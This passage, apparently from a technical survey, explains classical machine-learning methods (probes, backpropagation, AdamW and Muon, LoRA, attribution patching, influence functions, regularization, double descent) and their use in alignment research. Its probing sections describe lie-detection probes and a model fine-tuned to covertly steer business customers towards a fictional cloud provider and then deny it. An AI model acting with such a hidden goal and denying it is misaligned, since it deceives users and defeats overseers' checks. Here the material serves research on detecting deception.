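The long prompts on which the average of linear scores failed are an example of distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. Further training of the model itself is a worrying kind of shift for deception detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result where probes on four models fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 in new domains after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, even though that training never targeted the probes.

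A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 still finds a pattern but ranks the examples the wrong way round, which usually suggests that the label was correlated with something else in the training data. If every cat in the training photos sits on a sofa, for example, a classifier may learn to detect sofas. In Smith and colleagues' data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. An SAE helped them notice this, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods can also expose such patterns. Smith and colleagues normalized the formatting before running the comparison, so their 0.999 comes from cleaned data.

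Von Klinski and colleagues looked for correlated labels in eight earlier lie-detection probes, three of them from Apollo. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 answers. At first, each false answer followed a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that assigned the character, and each true answer followed the usual assistant prompt. Most of the probes did reasonably well, but a probe could pass this test by detecting only which system prompt was used. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the score of Apollo's probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama 3.3 70B. The score of Apollo's role-play probe fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

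A further test separated truth from obedience. For example, if the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, "(13)" is true but disobedient, and "[11]" is false but obedient. Seven of the eight earlier methods scored below chance on such examples. The eighth, a probe, ranked answers the wrong way round on some of the other tests. Apparently many lie detectors had learned to detect disobedience, because lying and disobedience tended to occur together in their training data.

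The remedy was to train the same kind of classifier on better data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a logistic regression on simple facts and included examples where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar recovery. At the final layer, probes trained only on obedient contexts scored near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of obedient and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The information was still in the activations, but the first probes had learned the wrong thing from their training examples. The known correlations are probably not the only ones, though. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific correlations but scored 0.171 on the characters.

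### New problems: memorization, use and belief

An image classifier only had to label photos correctly. Researchers often use a probe as evidence about the model whose activations it reads, and then high accuracy can mislead them even when the test data is clean.

The probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that used activations from ELMo, an LSTM language model, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A probe could do well by recognizing each word and memorizing its usual tag, even if ELMo represented nothing about grammar. To measure this, they created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorizing words'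 tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three are practically equal on the real task. The control task shows that the larger network could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing, so its result is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorized a lot, so even linear probes can learn something on their own. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

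*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. This seems right, so selectivity is only a rough measure of memorization. Researchers still use selectivity, and some now design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help when patched into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC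 margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

A control task cannot show that the model uses the information. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits. The probe's error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% after the random layers, although the network had not learned to do anything with the information. To find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. This test is essential for a claim about how a model reaches its answers, but less important for a monitor, because an unused signal can still give a correct warning.

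Lies are also harder to label than cat photos, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and that can change with the role it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's answers as lies if they contradict what the default assistant would say. Someone who thinks that beliefs belong to the character would score the same probes differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom it behaved normally. They suggest that with free users the model may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but a tester who talked to the model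 only as a free user would have missed the hidden goal.

### Nearest neighbours and support vector machines

The first assignment also taught two other classifiers, but neither has found a similar new use in this work. According to a CS231n slide that Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643* reuses, the nearest-neighbour classifier is "never used" on images because it is very slow at test time and distances between pixels are not informative. The underlying operation is common in language-model systems, however. Retrieval tools look up the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's vector, and distances between these vectors are informative.

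Logistic regression has mostly replaced the support vector machine (SVM), and none of the probes described above uses the SVM's loss. This probably matters little to researchers, since both methods find a linear boundary and logistic regression also gives a probability. Stanford no longer assigns the SVM, but Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, still assigned it with nearest neighbours and softmax at the University of Washington in January 2026.

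## Backpropagation and optimization

Fitting a probe means adjusting a few thousand weights until the loss stops falling, and pretraining a language model does the same with billions. Both require the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and backpropagation calculates all of these rates at once. The old courses taught it together with optimizers, which turn the rates into weight changes, and practical tricks for getting networks to train. The calculus is the same today, but several of the tricks are obsolete. Interpretability researchers also use these rates, called gradients, to measure what happens inside a trained model.

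### Backpropagation by hand

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input of a function. In training, as Nerrise (2026) told CS231n students, the function is the loss and the inputs are the weights. Johnson (2022), at the University of Michigan, taught the method with an example that fits on a napkin: f = (x + y)·z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass computes the result in two steps and keeps the intermediate value:

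q = x + y = 3, f = q·z = −12

The backward pass starts at f and works towards the inputs. Since f = q·z, the derivative of f with respect to z is q, which is 3, and the derivative with respect to q is z, which is −4. To get from q back to x, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the way:

∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂q · ∂q/∂x = −4 · 1 = −4

The same calculation gives −4 for y. As a check, if x rises to −1.99, q becomes 3.01 and f becomes −12.04, so f falls by four times the increase in x.

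A deep network is a longer chain of the same kind. Each operation needs only its own derivative and the number that comes back from the operation after it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are, whereas estimating the gradient by changing one weight at a time would take a forward pass for each weight. The repeated multiplication also makes gradients vanish in recurrent networks, since a product of many factors below one is close to zero.

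For a probe, the chain rule multiplies two derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, where y is 1 for "deceptive" and 0 for "honest", and the derivative of the score with respect to the weights is the activation vector h. The gradient for the weights is therefore (p − y)·h. In the three-number example above, h was (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and p was 0.75, so if the correct label is "deceptive", the gradient is (−0.5, 0.25, −0.125) for the weights and −0.25 for the offset.

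### From gradient descent to AdamW

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient g on a random batch of examples and moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η·g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the probe's weights go from (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) to (0.85, −0.425, 1.2125) and the offset from −1.5 to −1.475. The probability for this example rises from 0.75 to 0.78, and its loss falls from 0.29 to 0.25.

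The learning rate η is hard to choose. If the loss near its minimum is ½·a·w², the gradient is a·w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − η·a. When a = 10, a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks w by 10% per step, while a rate of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5, so w changes sign and moves further from the minimum every time. A network's loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and a rate small enough for the steep directions can make progress very slow in the shallow ones.

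Momentum helps by stepping along a running sum of past gradients:

m ← β·m + g, w ← w − η·m

With β = 0.9, gradients that keep pointing the same way build up to ten times the size of one gradient, and gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g, v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

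Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct the bias from starting both averages at zero, t is the step number, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At the first step m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so every weight moves by about η, whether its gradient is 100 or 0.01. Adam therefore works much better than SGD when gradients differ widely in size between weights.

AdamW, the version of Adam that became standard for language models, also subtracts η·λ·w at each step. This weight decay pulls each weight w towards zero, and AdamW applies it separately so that Adam's division doesn't rescale it.

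### What became of the practical advice

Students learned to search for a learning rate by trying values a factor of ten apart on short runs and then narrowing the range. They also learned to lower the rate during training, often by cutting it tenfold when progress stalled. Language-model developers still do both, but they use smoother schedules and add a warm-up, which raises the rate gradually at the start, when the weights are changing fast and Adam's averages rest on few gradients. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the smaller model's rate rose to 0.00027 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of training, and then fell to a tenth of that along a cosine curve.

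The right learning rate also depends on the batch size. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the gradient noise by B, so the variance of the step is proportional to η²/B. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer who doubles the batch should multiply the learning rate by √2 to keep the variance of the step constant.

The courses taught students to choose initial weights that keep the signal about the same size from layer to layer. They recommended a weight variance of 1/n for a layer that adds up n inputs, or 2/n if the layer sets negative values to zero, because such a layer multiplies the variance of the signal by roughly n times the variance of its random weights. If every layer shrinks the signal by 10%, only 0.5% is left after 50 layers. Most alignment researchers start from somebody else's trained weights, so they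 don't need to choose an initialization unless they use LoRA, where the choice still matters.

Batch normalization served a similar purpose during training. For each feature, it subtracts the mean over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. It made image networks much easier to train. Students heard that it worked by stopping the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting, but this explanation seems to have been wrong even for the networks of the time. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added noise after the normalization so that the distributions shifted a lot, and the network still trained about as well.

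Language models dropped batch normalization as well. It makes one example's output depend on the other examples in the batch, which is awkward when texts differ in length or the model generates one token at a time. Layer normalization works on a single token's vector, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. RMS normalization doesn't subtract the mean, and divides by the square root of the average squared entry. For the vector (3, −1, 1, 1), layer normalization gives about (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and RMS normalization gives about (1.73, −0.58, 0.58, 0.58), before the model applies its learned scaling. DeepSeek's models use RMS normalization, including on the queries and keys inside attention, where it keeps the scores from growing too large.

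Gradient checking meant comparing the gradient from backpropagation with a direct estimate, (f(w + h) − f(w − h)) / 2h for a small h, as in the example above where x was raised to −1.99. Students needed it because they wrote the backward pass themselves. Libraries such as PyTorch now derive it automatically, so hardly anyone checks gradients unless they are writing a new operation. People who write low-level code still compare fast code with a slower version they trust. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, check new GPU routines bit for bit against hand-written ones.

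Overfitting a tiny batch is still a useful test. The CS231n notes recommend training on about 20 examples first and making sure that the loss gets close to zero. A network that can't memorize 20 examples almost certainly has a bug. The same test works for fine-tuning a language model, where it can catch labels shifted by one token or a loss computed on the user's words instead of the model's. A related check is to measure the loss before any training. For ten classes it should be about log 10, or 2.3, and for a freshly initialized language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it should be about 11.8. If a pretrained model starts anywhere near 11.8, its weights probably didn't load properly.

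### Muon and the problem of weak baselines

AdamW treats a weight matrix as a long list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the fact that it is a matrix. Suppose that the momentum for a small matrix is

M = [3 1; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. M stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. Adam's first step would replace every entry with its sign, giving [1 1; 1 1], which changes the first direction and does nothing at all to the second. Muon makes all the stretching factors equal to one, which here gives [1 0; 0 1] and changes both directions equally. In general, if M = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, Muon steps along UVᵀ, which it approximates with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

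Inventors of new optimizers had often claimed that theirs trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimizers, tuning each one and AdamW separately. They defined the speed-up as the number of training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the rival needs. No rival had a speed-up above 1.4 on the smaller models. The speed-up of one rival, Muon, fell to about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores.

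Much of the difference came from badly tuned baselines, so the old lesson about learning-rate search also applies to reading other people's papers. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with the GPT-3 recipe on a model of about 100 million parameters, and Wen and colleagues nearly doubled its training speed by changing only the learning rate. Using the same settings for different optimizers didn't make the comparison fair either, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings also flipped late in training as the learning rate fell.

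Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, found otherwise on larger models. On their biggest, which had 72 billion parameters with 8 billion active for any one token, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size. The model trained with Muon also scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0 on average) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The two findings are probably compatible, because NVIDIA trained on batches of 25 million tokens or more, and AdamW does worse with very large batches. But Khona and colleagues set the learning rates by matching the size of the updates across optimizers, not by tuning each optimizer separately, so their AdamW baseline might not have been the strongest possible.

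Muon's extra matrix multiplications also take time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained very small models on a single GPU. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data, but given equal training time, AdamW's loss was 3% to 7% better on language. Muon's update took more than half of the training time, while AdamW's took less than a tenth. Large developers have a faster implementation of Muon, which would narrow that gap.

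DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights in the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and kept AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that for the model's successor, the company split the query and key weights by attention head before applying Muon, a variant that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 also found useful. It also replaced AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer with an update that evens out the rows and columns of the matrix and needs less memory. DeepSeek still used AdamW for the normalization weights and biases.

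### What alignment researchers train

Few alignment researchers pretrain large models. When prompting isn't enough, they usually fine-tune an open model, for instance to create a "model organism", a model with a deliberate fault such as a hidden goal. Ordinary fine-tuning still takes a lot of memory. The AdamW optimizer stores two running averages for each weight, and at four bytes each, these averages alone take 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

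Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The constant α sets the scale. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other.

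Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, describes when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. On datasets of the size typical in post-training, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end, provided they applied it to all layers. Restricting it to the attention matrices, as the original LoRA paper recommended, made it clearly worse, even with as many trainable parameters. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset was too large for its capacity, and in some cases when the batches were large.

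Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested 15, since changes to A barely affect the model until B has grown. Thinking Machines has no good theory of why the factor is about ten. The best LoRA rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, which the division by r partly explains. At the start of training, the loss curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was causing the rank to be ignored. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, from the 2026 ICML conference, treats the dependence on rank as a more serious problem, so it is still worth trying a few rates after changing the rank.

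In reinforcement learning, a rank-1 LoRA was enough. Schulman and colleagues estimate that the model learns about one bit from each attempt at a problem, because the only signal is whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

### Training settings that reverse a result

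Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people who switch their code to LoRA often leave the learning rate unchanged. They then train at about a tenth of the best rate and may decide that LoRA doesn't work. An alignment researcher could make a worse version of this mistake. If a model doesn't pick up a bad behaviour from a dataset, the model may be resistant to it or the training may have been too weak, and the researcher can't tell which after trying only one learning rate.

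Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of such a reversal in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained small models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then ran about 29,000 fine-tunings across four datasets. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss. In the 60-million-parameter models, it also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after pretraining on 2.4 billion tokens, but AdamW gave the better trade-off after pretraining on more.

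The reversal took fewer training tokens per parameter in larger models. On one mathematics dataset, it appeared at 320 tokens per parameter for a model with 30 million parameters, but at 10 for one with 600 million. Anyone who compared the optimizers on small, briefly trained models, or only by pretraining loss, would therefore have picked the wrong one for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that AdamW does better because it puts the correct token's score further above the average wrong score, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. When that ratio is large, the small changes from fine-tuning are less likely to overturn the prediction.

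These experiments measured forgetting of text, not of safety training, so refusals may not fade in the same way. But alignment researchers often ask whether a behaviour survives further training, and forgetting in these experiments depended on the optimizer and the amount of data. Models pretrained with AdamW also did consistently better when they were fine-tuned with AdamW.

LoRA can also affect conclusions about a model's internals. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions ("intruder dimensions") to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning doesn't. Shrinking these directions restored some of the models' performance on ordinary text, with little loss on the new task. A researcher who trains a hidden goal into a model with LoRA and then finds it in the weights may therefore have found an artifact of LoRA.

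### Attribution patching

Backpropagation can compute derivatives with respect to activations as easily as with respect to weights. Neel Nanda used this to speed up activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a model matter for an answer. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", it should continue with "John". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and measures how far the output moves towards "Mary". The usual measure, F, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

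Each replacement requires another forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the result instead. Let a₁ be the activation on the first prompt and a₂ its value on the second. For a small change, a function is close to its tangent, so

F(a₁) − F(a₂) ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · ∇F(a₂),

where ∇F(a₂) is the gradient of F with respect to the activation on the second prompt. Two forward passes supply all the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the researcher gets an estimate for every component at once. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each of them at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching costs about as much as four.

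The estimate is exact if F is linear in the activation. In Johnson's example, f is linear in q, so replacing q = 3 with q = 5 changes f by 2 · (−4) = −8, which matches the gradient estimate. If F is curved, the estimate can be far off. Suppose that F = σ(s), and that patching moves s from −6 to 2. The true change is 0.88, but the slope of σ at −6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.02, and an important component looks irrelevant.

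Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the whole residual stream. Normalization is probably part of the reason, because its response to large changes is far from linear. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which the method misses components that matter. One is the flat-curve problem, which occurs in attention when the softmax is saturated. The other occurs when a component's effects along different paths nearly cancel, so that a small error in one of them hides the total effect. They corrected for both, proposed using the fast method to shortlist components for real activation patching, and gave a way to bound the probability that the shortlist still misses something. Using the fast method this way is sensible because checking a false alarm requires only one more forward pass, while a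 missed component may never be tested.

### Influence functions

Influence functions apply the same idea to training data. They estimate how a model would have turned out if one training example had been missing, without training it again. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from statistics to image classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Suppose that the weights θ minimize the average loss over n examples, and that we add a little extra weight ε to example z. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero again, which gives

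dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of z on that example:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. A model with a single parameter θ and loss ½(θ − z)² shows how accurate the estimate is. On the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is the mean, 4. H is 1 and the gradient for the last example, 10, is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives a change in θ of −6/4 = −1.5 when that example is removed. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. With thousands of examples, the error would be negligible.

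Koh and Liang removed individual training images of handwritten digits, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions of influence functions. The match was very close for logistic regression, and the correlation was 0.86 for a small convolutional network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks, and that they were sensitive to depth and to whether training had used weight decay. The derivation assumes that there is a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither holds for a deep network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the formula roughly predicts the effect of briefly continuing to train the finished model with the example down-weighted, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. People want to know the effect of retraining from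 scratch without the example, which can be very different.

For a language model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximated H layer by layer and applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential texts tended to share phrases with the model's answer, while in large models they were more often related to it in theme, even across languages. Surprisingly, a text's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned the same two things as the prompt and answer but in the opposite order.

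Those findings concern broad patterns, which can hold even when individual estimates are quite inaccurate. Identifying the particular examples behind a behaviour is harder. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this on fine-tuned models, including by trying to find harmful training data, and the method performed poorly on most tasks. This was partly because of the approximation of H and fine-tuning runs that had not converged, but also because changes in the weights did not reliably predict changes in behaviour. With a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples, removing the suspicious ones and retraining the model is a better option.

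## Regularization and the bias–variance trade-off

A model can reach a training loss close to zero and still do badly on new data. This is overfitting, and regularization is any change to training meant to prevent it. Stanford still gave the subject half a lecture in its 2025 vision course. Most of the standard methods matter much less in pretraining than they did for small image datasets, but they become useful again whenever data is scarce. Alignment researchers also rely on a newer, related method, a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

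### Four remedies for overfitting

Suppose a student trains a large network on 500 cat photos and 500 dog photos. The network can memorize all 1,000, including irrelevant details such as a timestamp in the corner of one picture. The training loss keeps falling, while the loss on validation photos falls for a while and then rises.

The L2 penalty adds the squared weights to the loss:

total loss = training loss + λ·Σw²

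Large weights let a network react strongly to small details, so the penalty discourages the network from using details that help with only a few photos. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so people also call it weight decay.

Dropout sets a randomly chosen fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step and uses all of them after training. In a network trained to recognize cats, the part that responds to ears is sometimes active when the part that responds to whiskers is zeroed, so each has to be useful without the other. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, with the fraction set to one half.

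Early stopping keeps the weights from the point where validation loss was lowest. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored or cropped cat photos. Unlike the other remedies, it gives the network new information, namely that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Text has no equally safe alteration, since reversing a sentence usually ruins it.

### Bias and variance

The courses explained all this with a formula. Imagine drawing many training sets and training a model on each. For any one input, the models' predictions scatter around an average. The bias is the distance from that average to the true mean, the variance is the average squared scatter, and the noise is the randomness in the outcome itself:

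expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A small example shows how a penalty can help. An outcome is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its true mean is 2. The training set contains a single measurement z, and the model has a single weight w, whose value is its prediction. The loss (w − z)² + λw² is lowest at w = z/(1 + λ).

| λ | Possible predictions | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
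| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 or 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 6.5 |

Without a penalty, the model's predictions are right on average but reproduce the noise in its one measurement. With λ = 1, the predictions are biased but more accurate overall. With λ = 3, the data have little effect on them.

Early stopping can have the same effect as an L2 penalty. Starting from w = 0 with the loss ½(w − z)² and a learning rate of 0.5, one step of gradient descent gives w = z/2, the same result as adding the penalty ½λw² with λ = 1 and minimizing fully. Averaging many models, each trained on its own measurement, would remove the variance but leave the bias unchanged.

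Students also learned from this the rule of thumb that larger models have less bias and more variance, so test error is U-shaped and a medium-sized model is best. Unlike the formula, which is a theorem, the U-shape is only a claim about what happens as models grow, and it turned out to be incomplete.

### Text that a model sees only once

Pretraining removed the problem that most of these remedies address. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) explains that developers typically go through a huge corpus once, because repeating old text is inefficient while new text is plentiful. Every batch is therefore new to the model, so its loss before the update estimates the loss on unseen text. This leaves almost no gap between training and test loss for a regularizer to close. Models can still memorize passages that appear on many web pages, which is a problem for privacy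 and copyright but has little effect on the average loss.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) made an early case for training this way. For people without enough data, it suggested setting the dropout rate to zero in the first epoch (one pass through the data) and raising it as the data repeats. Dropout fell out of use gradually. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 10%, and Meta didn't report using any for LLaMA, its open model from 2023.

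Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) ran the first thorough test of the change in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Manning is the professor who taught CS224n. They pretrained BERT on 10 billion tokens, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for up to 1.5 million steps. They compared dropout rates of 0, 10% and 30%, as well as "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training. They measured the loss on held-out text, whether the Pythia models gave grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and how well BERT answered questions and recognized contradictions after fine-tuning.

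The models without dropout did best on every measure, though only marginally on contradictions. Early dropout also hurt performance, and higher rates hurt it more. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on during fine-tuning because they went through that data more than once.

Liu and colleagues also tried to edit facts in the BERT models. A gradient-based method succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while a method that works on the model's internal representations showed no notable difference. They suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. If so, this would also matter to interpretability researchers who try to locate knowledge. The explanation is still a guess, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards.

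Developers kept weight decay, usually at a value of 0.1 that goes back to GPT-3, but it now seems to serve a different purpose. Normalization layers largely cancel the overall size of the weights that feed them, so a step's effect depends on how much it changes the weights relative to their size. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the weight's size. Weight decay stops the weights from continually growing, which would make each step have less and less effect.

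A rough calculation gives the size at which they settle. If successive steps were unrelated, each would add about η² to the average squared weight, and decay would remove a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when

w² = η/(2λ).

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a typical weight settles near 0.039, and each step changes it by about 0.8%. These numbers are approximate because real steps are correlated. If this explanation is right, weight decay in pretraining is mostly a second way to control the learning rate. It would then be unsurprising that the best weight decay value differed so much between optimizers in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

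### When data runs short

New text for pretraining may become scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. To simulate a shortage, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation.

With the usual weight decay, overfitting returned. A model with 300 million parameters improved with repeated passes through the data, then got worse. Larger models didn't help much, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs for each.

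The old remedy also worked, at a much higher dose. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model (150 million parameters), 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. After this tuning, larger models were always better, and the loss closely followed

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this curve, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

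Training several models and averaging their predictions did better. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Three of them together beat 3.43, and the estimated limit for infinitely many was 3.34. That limit fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay, as one would expect from the bias–variance formula. Averaging lowers the ensemble's variance, so each member can fit the data more closely than a model used alone should. Kim and colleagues favour a slightly different explanation, that each member happens to learn different features of the data.

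They estimate that combining larger models with ensembles would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. Running eight models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the standard recipe trained on 73 billion.

The limits come from curves fitted to a handful of small models, so their second decimal place isn't very reliable, but the overfitting and the benefit of strong weight decay don't depend on those curves. Many alignment researchers already face a similar shortage of data. Someone who fine-tunes a model for several epochs on a few thousand conversations should expect overfitting and keep a validation set, as CS231n taught.

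### Double descent

More basically, the U-shaped curve didn't match practice. According to one textbook, a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", yet people kept training large networks to zero error and getting good results. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed what happens when models grow past the point where they can fit every training example.

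Belkin and colleagues fitted a model to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computes N random features of each image and learns a weight for each feature. As N rose, the test error fell and then climbed, as the bias–variance trade-off predicts. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every example and was useless on new digits. Beyond that, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and random forests.

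At the peak, there is essentially only one way to fit the data, and it usually requires huge weights whose effects cancel at the training examples but make the fitted curve swing wildly between them. With more features, there are many exact fits, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. In an example with ten data points, raising the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the weights from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

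So the textbook warning was wrong even for the networks of its time. The bias–variance formula is still correct, because it holds for any model. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019) points out that researchers have to measure bias and variance directly to test the trade-off, since test error can fall while variance is still rising.

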